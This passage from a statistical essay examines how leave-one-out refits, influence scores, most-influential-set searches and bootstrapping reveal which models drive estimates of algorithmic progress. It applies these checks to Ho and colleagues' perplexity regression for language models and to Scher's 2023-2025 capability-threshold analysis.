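Dropping an on-trend model changes the doubling time by at most about 0.2 months, and only by changing the compute slope. Dropping S changes it by 1.8 months and gives the true value. Dropping B moves it 1.3 months further from the true value.

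S and B have the same leverage, residual, left-out error and Cook's distance, and the regression fits the other six models perfectly whichever of the two is removed. An analyst can conclude that S and B conflict, because each implies a different time coefficient, but can't tell from these diagnostics which one to believe. Deciding that requires finding out how S's score and compute were measured.

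The beams show the same conflict in real data. The moisture coefficient is −0.27 in the full fit. Leaving out beam 4 changes it to −0.39, and leaving out beam 1, which has the largest studentized residual, changes it to −0.07. Hoaglin and Welsch say they would be reluctant to include either beam, since each moves every coefficient by about 1.0 to 1.5 standard errors. But they warn against automatic deletion, because an extreme point often supplies the most information about a coefficient, and removing it can make the estimate much less precise. Beam 4 is such a point, since it best separates density from moisture and its residual is unremarkable.

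Deleting models can also make the estimate impossible. Removing both S and B leaves only on-trend models, which cannot be used to separate compute from time. Cook notes that his measure is undefined when deleting a single point has this effect. Real models rarely lie exactly on the trend, so the refit will return a number, but with a very large standard error. A leave-one-out table should therefore show the standard error after each deletion as well as the doubling time, so that readers can tell whether the doubling time jumped because the remaining models contain almost no information on time or because the deleted model doesn't fit the pattern in the rest.

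### Leave-one-out cross-validation

Ho and colleagues chose their equation by leave-one-out cross-validation, which also deletes one model at a time but measures how well a formula predicts the deleted model. Hoaglin and Welsch note that the residuals of deleted observations are the basis of PRESS, a criterion of this kind that Allen proposed in 1974 for choosing regression variables.

A good cross-validation score is weak evidence that the estimated doubling time is right. The equations y = 10c + 5t and y = 8c + 7t both predict all five on-trend models perfectly. The first misses S by 4 points and the second misses B by 4, so they have the same total error over the seven models, but the first implies a doubling time of 7.2 months and the second 4.1. With 50 on-trend models instead of five, the average error would be so small that the cross-validated R² would look excellent for both.

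Cross-validation and influence use the same left-out errors but weight them differently. Cross-validation adds up the squared errors and gives every model the same weight. A model's influence on the time coefficient is its left-out error multiplied by d_i/Σd², which is zero for a model on the trend. In the example, the newest on-trend model has a left-out error of 1.25 points, which counts in the cross-validation score but has no effect on the time coefficient. The high cross-validated R² in the perplexity study is therefore evidence that the chosen equation predicts held-out models well, but only a refit can show how much any one of those models moves the doubling time.

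### Several models at once

Leaving out one model at a time can miss the joint influence of a group, a problem statisticians call masking. Suppose that S's developers also released a near-copy, S′, with the same date, the same compute and the same inflated score of 14. The regression on all eight models gives a time coefficient of 6.22 and a doubling time of 5.1 months. Leaving out either S or S′ raises the doubling time only to 5.4 months, because the other still distorts the estimate. Leaving out both raises it to 7.2 months.

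The residuals are misleading in this case. The two wrong models each have a residual of 0.87, and B, which is right, has 1.74. When each model is left out of the fit in turn, the prediction error is 1.4 for each of the wrong models and 4 for B. An analyst who checked one model at a time would suspect B.

With 200 models, refitting without every possible pair takes only 19,900 fits, but there are about 2 × 10^16 sets of ten, so the analyst has to think about which groups to leave out, as the Carnegie Mellon notes advise. For language models, the obvious groups are all models from one paper, model family or laboratory, because they are likely to share training text, evaluation code and mistakes. Partial leverages add up, so an analyst can first calculate a group's share of the information about the time coefficient. If a laboratory's models hold 70% of it, the refit without them will be imprecise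 even if nothing is wrong with them. Limiting each paper to three models, as the perplexity study does in its main fit, reduces masking but doesn't remove it, since three models with a shared error can still mask one another's influence.

Groups chosen in advance will miss influential sets that cut across papers and laboratories. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) describes a way to search for them. The method gives every data point a weight of 1 and calculates how fast the quantity of interest would change as each weight fell. This derivative is called the influence score. The method then takes the points with the largest scores in the chosen direction, up to a small share of the data, and adds their scores to predict the effect of dropping them all. Refitting without those points checks the prediction. If the refit changes the conclusion,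 the conclusion is fragile, even if the approximation did not find the worst possible set.

They applied this to a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on business profit was −4.55 dollars per two weeks (adjusted for purchasing power), with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one particular household changed it to 0.4. An estimate so close to zero can easily change sign, but removing 15 households produced a statistically significant gain of 7.03, with a standard error of 2.55. Other results they examined survived the removal of 5% or even 10% of the data.

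Broderick and colleagues trace this fragility to the signal-to-noise ratio. For a regression with one explanatory variable, the noise is roughly the scatter of the outcome divided by the spread of the explanatory variable. For the time coefficient, the relevant spread is the spread of the date residuals, which is small when nearly all models are on trend. Results can be fragile even when the regression model is correct and the data contain no gross outliers, and a larger sample does not remove the fragility. Broderick and colleagues advise researchers to keep fragile results but treat them as less likely to carry over to somewhat different populations.

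The method suits large surveys better than small collections of models. Its bound on the effect of dropping 1% of the data implies that the approximation could predict a change of sign for an estimate up to about 13 standard errors from zero with 16,500 observations, but only up to about 1.4 with 200. The sign of the time coefficient is also seldom the issue, since few people doubt that efficiency has improved. Researchers can instead apply the method to the doubling time, because it works for any smooth function of the coefficients.

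The influence-score approximation is weakest for models like S. The score for S's effect on the time coefficient is d_S r_S / Σd², or 0.36, but the actual change is 1. The score leaves out the factor 1/(1 − h), which is close to 1 when leverage is near zero but 2.8 when leverage is 0.64. For the doubling time without S, the approximation gives 6.0 months instead of 7.2. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, tested several such methods on ordinary least squares and found that many of them missed real fragility. The failures included a single point with extremely high leverage and a small residual, and a small clump of points far from the rest, which resembles S and S′.

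Only a stepwise method passed all of Huang and colleagues' tests. It removes the single point whose removal changes the estimate most, refits, and repeats. The idea goes back to Belsley, Kuh and Welsch. This method can also fail. In the eight-model example, a stepwise search for the largest change in either direction first removes B, which raises the time coefficient by 0.78. The regression then fits the remaining models perfectly, so removing any one more changes nothing, and the search misses the pair S and S′, whose removal would have lowered the coefficient by 1.22. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give a similar case with five points, in which the most influential single point does not belong to the most influential set of three. Huang and colleagues asked only whether some small set could reverse a conclusion, which is easier than finding the exact worst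 set.

Konrad and Kuschnig find the exact set without trying every combination. For a set G of removed models, they write the change in the coefficient as a ratio:

change = Σ_{i in G} d_i r_i / Σ_{i not in G} d_i².

The numerator is large when the removed models pull the estimate in the same direction. The denominator is the information on time that remains after the removal, so removing off-trend models increases the effect of every other discrepancy. The algorithm starts with a guess for the largest possible change, η, and gives each model the score d_i r_i + η d_i². It selects the k models with the highest scores, where k is the number of models to remove, calculates the change from removing them, and uses that as the next η. When the selection stops changing, it is the set whose removal changes the estimate most. Each round takes time proportional to the number of models, whereas trying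 every set of ten out of 100 models would take about 200 days at a microsecond per set.

The result is exact only if the date residuals stay fixed after the deletion, but a full refit recomputes them from the remaining models. The difference matters when there are few models. For S alone, the ratio gives 2.86/4, or 0.71, and the refit gives 1. For S and B together, the ratio is 0/0, which is an appropriate warning. In a dataset of a couple of hundred models the difference would usually be small, but it still makes sense to refit without the set the algorithm finds.

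Some set of observations is always the most influential, so finding one proves nothing by itself. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) gives a formal test of whether a set has more influence than ordinary sampling variation would produce. The paper treats influential sets as a natural feature of data that usually holds valuable information. The test applies to linear regression and needs further work to extend to other kinds of model.

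### Nonlinear fits

The one-line equation for ln L is linear in its coefficients, so all the formulas above apply to it. The published perplexity equation has coefficients in exponents, so there is no fixed matrix X from which to calculate leverage. The usual substitute is the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of each fitted value with respect to each coefficient. Near the best fit, a small change in the coefficients changes the fitted values almost linearly, with J in place of X. Leverage is then the diagonal of J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ, and partial leverage follows from regressing one column of J on the others.

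A model can have leverage on a coefficient in that equation only if the term containing the coefficient is a noticeable part of the model's loss. Let P be the fitted parameter term, (A / N^α_param) × exp[−α_year (Y − Y₀)]. Its derivative is −(Y − Y₀)P with respect to α_year and −(ln N)P with respect to α_param, so the model's date and size both enter multiplied by P. A model whose loss comes almost entirely from the data term has a P close to zero, so it carries almost no information on α_year, however far it is from the compute trend. The data term works the same way for β_year and β_data.

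In a nonlinear regression, leverage depends on the fitted coefficients and through them on the scores, so removing one model changes the leverage of the others in ways that no formula captures exactly. The shortcut for the effect of a deletion also becomes an approximation. Broderick and colleagues derive the corresponding influence scores for any estimator that solves a smooth equation, using the derivatives of that equation, which software can compute automatically. Their version includes the curvature of the fitted surface, which the leverage formula above ignores. With fewer than 200 models, it is simpler to refit the equation without each model in turn. The optimiser should start each refit from several places, because a nonlinear fit can stop at a different local solution and change the estimates for reasons unrelated to the deleted model.

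### Resampling the models

Bootstrapping also leaves models out. Each resample is the same size as the original dataset but is drawn with replacement, so it omits some models and repeats others. In a large dataset, any given model is missing from about 37% of resamples.

For the seven models, with S at 14, the chance that a resample contains neither S nor B is (5/7)⁷, or about 9.5%. Those resamples cannot separate compute from time. About 24.5% of resamples contain S without B, and nearly all of these give 4.1 months. Another 24.5% contain B without S and give 7.2 months. The remaining 41.5% contain both and mostly fall in between. The distribution therefore has a spike at each end, and some resamples give no estimate. A reported interval of 4.1 to 7.2 months would hide both facts. An analyst should look at the whole distribution, because two separate peaks are a sign that a few models disagree.

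Adding more on-trend models does not help. If two models out of 200 supplied all the information about the effect of release date, 13% of bootstrap resamples would contain neither. If ten models supplied it equally, almost every resample would include at least one of them, but the estimate would still vary with how many times each was drawn.

Software seldom reports an error when a resample cannot separate release date from compute. It may drop the resample, which makes the interval too narrow, or return an arbitrary solution. In a regularised regression, like the one Ho and colleagues use, the penalty determines the solution. With five on-trend models and a squared penalty, the 15 points a year split equally, with 7.5 for compute and 7.5 for time. The resulting doubling time of 3.6 months comes from the penalty rather than the data.

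With only 100 resamples, as in the perplexity study's main estimate, each end of a 95% interval depends on the two or three most extreme refits. Drawing models one at a time also treats S and S′ as independent evidence. Drawing whole papers or whole laboratories avoids that but gives a wider interval.

Resampling cannot show that S is wrong. The bootstrap shows how much the estimate depends on which of the available models happen to be in the dataset, but if every small recent model had an inflated score, all resamples would share the error.

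### When the time coefficient may be zero

The doubling time is a ratio with the time coefficient in the denominator, so its confidence interval can be unbounded when the data don't rule out a time coefficient of zero. This is known as Fieller's problem, after Edgar Fieller, who worked out confidence limits for such ratios.

Fieller's method tests each candidate value of the ratio instead of estimating the ratio's standard error. If ρ is the true value of β/γ, then β − ργ is zero. This difference is a simple combination of two estimated coefficients, with a variance of

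var(β) − 2ρ cov(β, γ) + ρ² var(γ).

An analyst keeps every ρ for which the estimate of β − ργ is within 1.96 standard errors of zero, and converts those values into doubling times. If the estimated coefficients in the seven-model example equal the true values, 10 for compute and 5 for time, and the scores have a scatter of 2 points, the compatible doubling times run from 4.7 to 11.5 months. This is slightly wider than the earlier range of 4.9 to 11.4 months, which ignored the uncertainty in the total.

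If the scatter is 8 points, the standard error of the time coefficient is 2.8, and its 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 10.5, which includes zero. The compatible doubling times then start at about 1 month and have no upper limit. They also include an infinite doubling time, which would mean no progress, and negative values below −103 months, which would mean that methods are getting worse and effective compute is halving every 8.6 years or more slowly. The set takes this form whenever the time coefficient does not differ significantly from zero at the chosen confidence level.

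The same set looks less strange as a growth rate, where it runs from −0.035 to 3.6 powers of ten of effective compute a year, an ordinary interval that contains zero. A rate is safer to report as long as the compute slope, which is its denominator, is clearly above zero.

Sorting bootstrapped doubling times by size can make the upper limit of their confidence interval much too low. As the time coefficient falls towards zero across resamples, the doubling time rises to 50 months, then 500, and just past zero it becomes −500. Sorting by size puts that last resample below the fastest progress, although it belongs next to the slowest. Sorting by growth rate puts every resample in the right place. This matters for the preprint version of the perplexity study, where the two coefficients on year had a zero or negative sum in about one resample in twenty. Neither coefficient was significant individually,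 so the separate doubling times for effective parameters and effective data have no finite upper limit.

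## Which data carry the 2012-2023 perplexity estimate

Ho and colleagues tested 15 forms of the equation on their perplexity data, each at six strengths of regularisation. For each of the 90 combinations, they refitted the equation leaving out one model at a time and published the average squared error of the predictions. That error measures how well an equation predicts a held-out model, not how far the model moves the doubling time. Each refit also has its own coefficients, and so its own doubling time, which means the preferred equation must have produced nearly 200 doubling times. Ranking the models by influence requires that list, but neither version of the paper includes it.

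Nobody else seems to have published such a ranking either. Epoch AI keeps its code in a public repository, lm-algorithmic-progress, so anyone could calculate one. Until someone does, there is no basis for attributing the preprint's estimate of 8.4 months or the NeurIPS version's 6.1 months to a particular model. The paper does report fits to parts of the data and fits that define the variables differently, which give some idea of where the estimate is fragile.

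### Models removed before the regression

The largest deletions happened before any fitting. Ho and colleagues count about 410 models in their appendix and write that 370 of them have the four entries the equation needs, but their analysis starts with only 231. Their exclusion rules probably account for most of the gap, but Ho and colleagues do not list the roughly 140 missing models.

The rules matter for the time coefficient because they exclude the models with the most leverage. Besides models that look up text, Ho and colleagues left out those that use pruning, compression or distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a larger one). These techniques are meant to produce small models that perform well, so a recent model of this kind would tend to be far below the compute trend, like S in the seven-model example. Leaving them out is reasonable, since they scale differently from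 ordinary models, but the paper has no fit that includes them.

In papers with ten or more models, Ho and colleagues also prioritized those with the lowest perplexity in their category. Selecting on the outcome makes the sampled models better than the typical model of their date. This would bias the time coefficient only if the selection was stronger in some years than in others, which is possible but unknown.

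### Training text and release date

Nearly all of the fitted progress comes through the data term, so the headline figure depends mostly on β_year / β_data, the effect of a later date divided by the effect of more training text.

Many models tell us little or nothing about β_data. Models trained only on a benchmark's own training set all have the same D, apart from small differences in tokenization, and the equation's separate constant for each benchmark absorbs the effect of that shared value. The estimate of β_data has to come mainly from models trained on other text, usually much more of it. According to Ho and colleagues, early models in the dataset often trained only on the benchmark text, while later ones generally pretrained on a larger collection. The amount of training text is therefore correlated with date, as compute is, and the models that separate the effect of data from that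 of date are recent ones trained only on benchmark text and early ones trained on a large collection. Ho and colleagues do not report how many there are of each.

### Models with unknown epoch counts

A model's position relative to the trend also depends on whether repeated passes through the training text, called epochs, are counted. The preferred equation ignores them and takes D as the number of tokens in the training set. Some papers in the dataset report between 100 and 1,000 epochs, and a run of 100 epochs uses 100 times as many operations as 6ND gives with this D. If compute doubles every six months, a factor of 100 equals 3.3 years of the trend and a factor of 1,000 about five years. A small model trained for hundreds of epochs can therefore be far below the trend when epochs are ignored but on it when they are counted.

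Ho and colleagues tested two other definitions. One is tokens seen, the training set size multiplied by the number of epochs. The other also counts repeated passes but gives them diminishing value, because experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues had found much smaller benefits after about four epochs. When a paper did not report the number of epochs, Ho and colleagues either dropped the model or assumed one epoch. Dropping these models removed about 90 in the preprint and about 100 in the NeurIPS version, between 40% and half of the sample. The table gives the median doubling time in months, with its 95% interval.

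| D measured as | Unknown epoch counts | Preprint | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens seen | models dropped | 3.5 (1.4 to 20.9) | 3.0 (0.9 to 22.0) |
| Tokens seen | set to one | 9.1 (4.8 to 16.9) | 1.7 (−7.3 to 20.2) |
| Diminishing returns | models dropped | 5.7 (1.7 to 28.0) | 3.4 (0.9 to 10.9) |
| Diminishing returns | set to one | 9.2 (4.8 to 18.1) | 5.8 (2.4 to 16.4) |

The fairest comparison is between rows that use the same definition of D. In the preprint, with tokens seen, dropping the 90 models changes the median from 9.1 to 3.5 months, a factor of 2.6. This is the largest change from any deletion in the preprint, but it could still be chance, because an estimate from half the sample naturally differs from an estimate from the whole. A rough calculation from the two intervals, on a logarithmic scale, gives a standard error for that difference of a factor of about 1.8,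 so the observed change is about 1.6 standard errors.

The NeurIPS version doesn't reproduce the pattern. Dropping the models there lengthens the doubling time from 1.7 to 3.0 months if D is tokens seen, but shortens it from 5.8 to 3.4 months if repeated passes have diminishing value. In the preprint, Ho and colleagues concluded that their result was robust to the definition of D. In the later version, they call the same set of estimates highly noisy and note that using tokens seen with assumed epochs gives no statistically significant gain in efficiency. They question the assumption of one epoch, and distrust tokens seen as a measure because it treats the thousandth pass over a text as equal to the first.

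The coefficients behind these medians are another reason for caution. In the NeurIPS fit with tokens seen and the 100 models dropped, effective data grows by a factor of roughly 50 a year, while effective parameters shrink by about 40% a year. Neither rate is believable, and the combined doubling time looks less strange only because the two errors partly cancel.

### Transformers and everything else

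Ho and colleagues also refitted the equation to the 127 non-transformers alone. In the preprint, this gave a central estimate of 8.8 months, close to the headline estimate, but with a 95% interval of −30.6 to 34.8 months. They describe the result as extremely noisy and no longer significant, and attribute this to losing roughly half the data.

Effective compute grows 27% a year at the upper end of this interval and shrinks 24% a year at the lower end. The doubling times between them imply faster growth or faster decline, so the interval does not mean "anything from a small loss to slow progress". No change would be an infinite doubling time, which lies outside the interval at both ends. If Ho and colleagues sorted their resamples by doubling time, as the percentiles they report elsewhere suggest, the 5% they cut off are the resamples with the least change in either direction.

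The interval does show that more than one resample in 40 produced a negative doubling time, so the non-transformer data are not enough to determine even the sign of progress at the usual confidence level. The NeurIPS version reports a corresponding 90% interval of −11.7 to 8.0 months and no central estimate. The upper end of that interval is below the preprint's central estimate of 8.8 months, which also suggests that the numbers are too unstable to interpret.

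Either one group therefore carries much more information than the other, or the information comes from comparing the two. A fit to transformers alone would help decide between these explanations, but neither version includes one. If most of the information comes from the comparison, the estimate depends on treating a change of architecture in 2017 as part of a smooth yearly trend.

Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's contribution by adding a factor that multiplies the loss of every transformer in the dataset. The estimated reduction in reducible loss is 4.6% in the preprint and 5.4% in the NeurIPS version. At a training budget of 10^25 FLOP, this is equivalent to 7.2 times as much compute in the preprint (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7) and 9.6 times as much in the NeurIPS version (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5). They equate either figure with nearly two years of progress.

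Giving the transformer its own factor shortens the implied doubling time from 8.7 to 5.7 months in the preprint and from 6.6 to 3.4 months in the NeurIPS version, using the same conversion as the main estimate. One would expect the opposite, since the new factor should take over part of what release date explained. The date coefficient for data rises from 0.036 to 0.055 in the preprint and from 0.038 to 0.052 in the NeurIPS version, while the return to data falls from 0.040 to 0.029 and from 0.030 to 0.018. This is probably because the transformers in the dataset also tend to have more training text, so the factor takes over some of the effect of scale as well as time. The standard errors are large (0.014 on the 0.018), and the paper doesn't give doubling times for this fit. Still, adding one term that doesn't treat any single model as unusual raises the implied rate by half or more.

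Splitting the period by date gives a similar result. Ho and colleagues allowed the rate of progress to change once, testing the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 in turn. The doubling time was always shorter after the change, but the difference was very pronounced only for 2017. They call the test underpowered and do not infer a speed-up. The dataset has relatively few models from before 2017, so a handful of early models must have a lot of leverage on the estimated rate for the earlier period.

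### One total and two year coefficients

Ho and colleagues acknowledge, in Epoch AI's summary of the work, that better algorithms and larger training runs have historically come together, which makes their contributions hard to separate. The two year coefficients in the preferred equation are also hard to separate from each other. In the NeurIPS version, the sum of these coefficients was positive in 94.9% of 1,000 resamples, but a high value of one again came with a low value of the other.

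The doubling time depends on how progress is split between the year coefficients for parameters and data, because the formula divides each coefficient by its own exponent before adding them. The exponent is 0.083 for parameters and 0.030 for data, so progress assigned to the data term counts nearly three times as much as progress assigned to the parameter term.

The NeurIPS coefficients are −0.001 a year for parameters and 0.038 for data, which imply a doubling time of 6.6 months. Moving 0.02 from the data term to the parameter term changes them to 0.019 and 0.018, and the doubling time becomes 10 months. The fitted losses for the smallest models in the dataset hardly change, because the coefficients have the same sum and the two terms are of similar size for those models (about 2.5 and 2.2). A move of 0.02 is about one standard error on either coefficient, so the 10-month estimate is well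 within the uncertainty of the fit.

Cross-validation can't settle how progress divides between parameters and data, because the way the date enters the equation makes almost no difference to the predictions. One of the 15 equations allows no progress in parameters, and another allows none in data. In the preprint their best errors are 0.0487 and 0.0493, against 0.0486 for the preferred equation, which allows both. In the NeurIPS version they are 0.0467 and 0.0461, against 0.0468, so the equation with no progress in data is marginally the best of the three, although the preferred equation puts nearly all of the progress in data. An equation with no time term has an error of about 0.063 in both versions, so the date clearly helps to predict loss.

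The choice among the preprint's ten best combinations makes a lot of difference to the doubling time. Their errors are all between 0.0485 and 0.0492, a range of 1.5%, but their pooled doubling times run from 1.5 to 17.6 months, a factor of 12. Part of that spread is sampling uncertainty, because the pool contains resamples from each equation, but the preferred equation alone covers only 4.5 to 14.3 months, a factor of 3.

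The mean squared error in the loss is 0.0486, so a typical prediction misses by about 0.22, or a factor of 1.25 in perplexity. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of better methods lowers perplexity by around 10%. The typical miss for one model is about as large as two years of progress, so the estimate needs many models, and a few with high partial leverage can move it.

### Matching models by performance

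The comparisons at a fixed level of performance need no compute slope because every model in them has nearly the same loss, so they avoid having to split the gain between release date and training compute. In the preprint, these comparisons gave 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, 5.9 for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Gopher.

The NeurIPS version drops the GPT-2 and Gopher comparisons without explanation and adds ALiBi, a transformer variant, at 16.6 months. It keeps Megatron-LM, but the figure changes from 14.9 to 11.7 months. The reference and the range of losses are the same, so the change presumably comes from the corrected data.

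The Megatron-LM and ALiBi comparisons overlap heavily, with three models (ALiBi, Infinity-former and B2T connection) appearing in both plots. Their stated loss ranges, 2.87 to 3.06 for Megatron-LM and 1.18 to 1.34 for ALiBi, don't overlap, but the ALiBi range is almost certainly in base-10 logarithms. In natural logarithms it is 2.72 to 3.09, which contains the Megatron-LM range. After this conversion, the two estimates describe practically the same level of performance and differ mainly in their starting point (2019 or 2020 for Megatron-LM, 2022 for ALiBi). Changing the handful of models used to fit the line changes the doubling time by 40%.

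Ho and colleagues consider these figures consistent with their regression because both are inside the pooled 90% interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. But both matched estimates are above the preferred equation's 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months, at about two and three times its median of 6.1 months. Each relies on too few models to outweigh the regression. Still, in the corrected data, the only estimates that don't require separating compute from time both imply slower progress than the preferred equation does, whereas two of the three in the preprint implied faster progress.

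### Errors in single measurements

If a few off-trend models dominate the estimate, small flaws in their scores matter more than similar flaws in other models' scores. Ho and colleagues estimate the size of several known sources of variation in perplexity. Using pieces of words as tokens instead of whole words lowered the perplexity of one older LSTM by about 30%. Reversing the quirks of WikiText-103's word-level format improved another result by about 10%. Moving the evaluation window forward in larger steps, which saves computation on large models, can raise perplexity by around 10%. If perplexity improves by 10% a year, the change of tokens equals more than three years of progress.

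"Algorithmic progress in language models" also notes that models trained without Wikipedia text, such as GPT-2, do worse on the WikiText benchmarks. In a separate experiment, a reimplementation of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters had a WikiText perplexity of 8.27, and adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a training set of the same size reduced it to 5.59. That reduction equals nearly four years of progress if perplexity falls 10% a year. A penalty of this kind on an early model that is large for its date, like B in the seven-model example, makes later progress look faster than it was. No one has published whether GPT-2 is in that position in this dataset, or how much the doubling time would change without it.

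Ho and colleagues reply that a 10% yearly fall in perplexity is much larger than any plausible yearly drift in evaluation procedures. This is a good answer to the worry that all scores have drifted together, but a weaker one for single models, whose scores could be off by 30%. How much such an error changes the time coefficient depends on the model's partial leverage. They consider longer context windows (the amount of preceding text a model can use) a more serious confounder. A rough calculation suggests that longer context reduced loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did, though they regard it as a form of progress.

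The NeurIPS version includes one test that drops models to check for measurement problems. Ho and colleagues sorted their models by whether they had trained on the benchmark's training text, its test text, or both. About 2% had trained on neither, 85% on the training text only, and about 13% on the test text as well, which inflates their scores. With only the 85%, the median is 5.7 months (90% interval 1.7 to 12.6), compared with 6.1 for the full sample. Models like GPT-2 presumably belong to the 2%, so this fit probably excludes them along with the contaminated ones. The small change is the paper's best evidence that neither contamination nor a lack of training on the benchmark drives the result, although the two could have had opposite effects that cancelled out.

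### The equation with compute alone

The regression on total compute and date is the simplest way to separate their effects, but its published results look the worst. Its coefficients are implausible, and its cross-validation error in the preprint was 0.72, against about 0.05 for the preferred equation.

The error of 0.72 is suspiciously large. An R² of 0.91 and an error of 0.0486 imply that the losses in the dataset have a variance of about 0.54, so an equation with an error of 0.72 did worse than guessing the average loss for every model. A regression with its own constant rarely does this unless the optimiser fails or a few held-out models get wild predictions, and either would be a fault of the fit more than of the formula. The fall to 0.055 in the NeurIPS version also suggests that the earlier figure was wrong. The exponent of 0.004, its interval and the range of doubling times (one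 to five months) are identical in both versions, so Ho and colleagues may not have re-estimated them with the corrected data. If a few extreme predictions did produce the 0.72, those models would be candidates for an influence check.

### How Ho and colleagues defend the estimate

Their main defence is that the median changes little when they alter the equation. The table gives the results in months for the preferred equation and the alternatives.

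| Variant | Preprint, median (95% interval) | NeurIPS version, median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) |
| Compute divided optimally between parameters and data | 8.6 (4.5 to 14.5) | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) |
| Irreducible loss included | 8.8 (4.2 to 18.7) | 5.4 (2.4 to 10.8) |
| Vocabulary size included | 8.0 (4.0 to 17.1) | 5.5 (2.6 to 11.8) |
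| Correlated errors within a paper | 8.1 (2.9 to 13.8) | 4.5 (1.5 to 9.9) |

The medians of the preprint's regression variants differ by at most 0.8 months, but every one of them falls by 2.3 to 3.6 months between the two versions. Changing the equation moved the preprint's preferred estimate by at most 0.4 months, while correcting the data moved it by 2.3. The corrections were small enough for Ho and colleagues to describe them only as fixing identified errors, which leaves open which entries changed and how much each one mattered. Comparing the two datasets would probably be the quickest way to find influential models. The agreement among the variants is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they all use the same models and so share the same correlation between date and scale.

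The same limitation applies to their estimate that scaling explains 60% to 95% of the performance gains and algorithms 5% to 40%. They calculated these shares using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. The calculation starts from the fitted coefficients, so any error in the regression's split between release date and training compute carries over to the shares.

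Two of Ho and colleagues' precautions concern groups of similar models. They cap the number of models per paper at three, and in the correlated-errors variant they keep every model and estimate how strongly the errors of models from the same paper are correlated. The estimated correlation is about 0.45, which they call not very strong. But at that correlation, three models from one paper count as about 1.6 independent ones when estimating the paper's average error, and 14 models count as about 2.

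Models from the same paper normally share a publication date, so comparing them can show the return to scale but not the effect of time. The time coefficient has to come from comparisons between papers. An error shared by all of one paper's models, such as a mistake in the team's evaluation code, doesn't average out however many models the team reports, so the relevant sample size for this coefficient is closer to the number of papers than to the number of models. The correlated-errors variant accounts for this by resampling whole papers, and its interval is the widest of the five in the NeurIPS version relative to its median. It does not measure the influence of any single paper, which would take one more refit for each paper.

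## Which models set the trend in 2023-2025 capability data

The perplexity study's comparisons at a fixed level of performance each used only a handful of models. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses the same idea on much newer models and at many levels of performance. Scher, who works on technical AI governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, calls it a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes. He estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability fell by about 60× a year between 2023 and 2025, or by 16× a year on a different average of the same numbers. The usual figure from the perplexity regression is 3× a year.

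Part of the gap arises because the two methods measure different things. Ho and colleagues studied pretraining alone. Scher studies "catch-up" progress, meaning how little training compute later developers need to match an existing capability. That includes gains from post-training and from training small models on the outputs of larger ones. This measure does not directly show how fast better methods improve the most capable models.

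### One line for each capability bucket

Scher takes his compute figures from Epoch AI's database, with a few corrections, and keeps only models whose estimates Epoch AI grades "Confident" or "Likely". For capability he uses the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company. In the version he used, the index was an average of ten benchmark scores. He then works through thresholds of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 65:

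1. Collect all models that score at or above the threshold. This is the capability bucket.
2. Go through them in order of release and keep each one that used less training compute than every model before it. The models he keeps form the bucket's efficiency frontier.
3. Fit a straight line to the base-10 logarithm of their compute against release date. The slope gives the yearly fall in powers of ten.

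The table shows the nine buckets in his main average. The last two columns come from his leave-one-out test, in which he removes one frontier model at a time, recalculates the frontier (since removing one model can bring others onto it) and refits the line.

| Threshold | Models in bucket | On the frontier | Weight | Slope | Lowest slope with one model out | Highest slope with one model out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
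| 5 | 80 | 7 | 5 | 1.20 | 0.96 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | 5 | 1.85 | 0.06 | 7.01 |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | 8 | 1.04 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | 9 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 1.52 |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | 9 | 2.32 | 1.70 | 2.50 |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | 8 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.41 |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | 8 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 3.98 |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | 8 | 1.22 | 0.93 | 4.22 |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | 8 | 4.48 | 3.52 | 5.32 |

Scher weights the buckets by his own judgement. He gives no weight to those from 50 to 65, which have only one or two frontier models each, and less weight to the lowest ones, partly because developers now seldom build or test very weak models. The weighted mean slope is 1.76 powers of ten a year, or 57× (he rounds it to 60×), so the compute needed halves every two months. The median slope, taken over all the buckets that have one, is 1.21 powers of ten a year, or 16×, so the compute needed halves about every three months.

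Buckets 45 and 25 account for nearly all of the difference between 60× and 16×. Bucket 45 has 12% of the weight but supplies 30% of the weighted total. Removing it lowers the mean to 1.39, or 25× a year, and removing bucket 25 as well lowers it to 1.23, or 17× a year.

### How this differs from a joint regression

Unlike the perplexity regression, this method regresses compute on date alone, so collinearity is not a problem. However, the fit leaves out most of the data, using only seven of the 80 models in bucket 5.

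Performance is also only roughly fixed, because each bucket has a minimum score but no maximum. GPT-4 scores 21.5 on the index, yet it counts as the first model in buckets 5, 10, 15 and 20 because the dataset has no earlier, weaker model. (GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 8.3 but has no compute estimate.) Some of the fall in bucket 5 therefore comes from replacing GPT-4 with much weaker models that just clear the threshold. Scher acknowledges that this makes the lowest three slopes misleadingly steep, which is another reason for their lower weights.

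Errors in the compute figures do not cancel either. If Epoch AI's estimate for a model is too high, the model usually drops off the frontier and does no harm, unless it was the first in its bucket. If the estimate is too low, the model goes on the frontier and stays there. If the estimates had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 powers of ten (a factor of two), the lowest estimate among ten equally efficient models would on average be about 0.46 powers of ten too low, and among fifty about 0.67. The frontier would therefore keep sinking as models accumulated, even without progress. An effect of this size is small next to slopes of one or more a year, but a single gross error could matter more.

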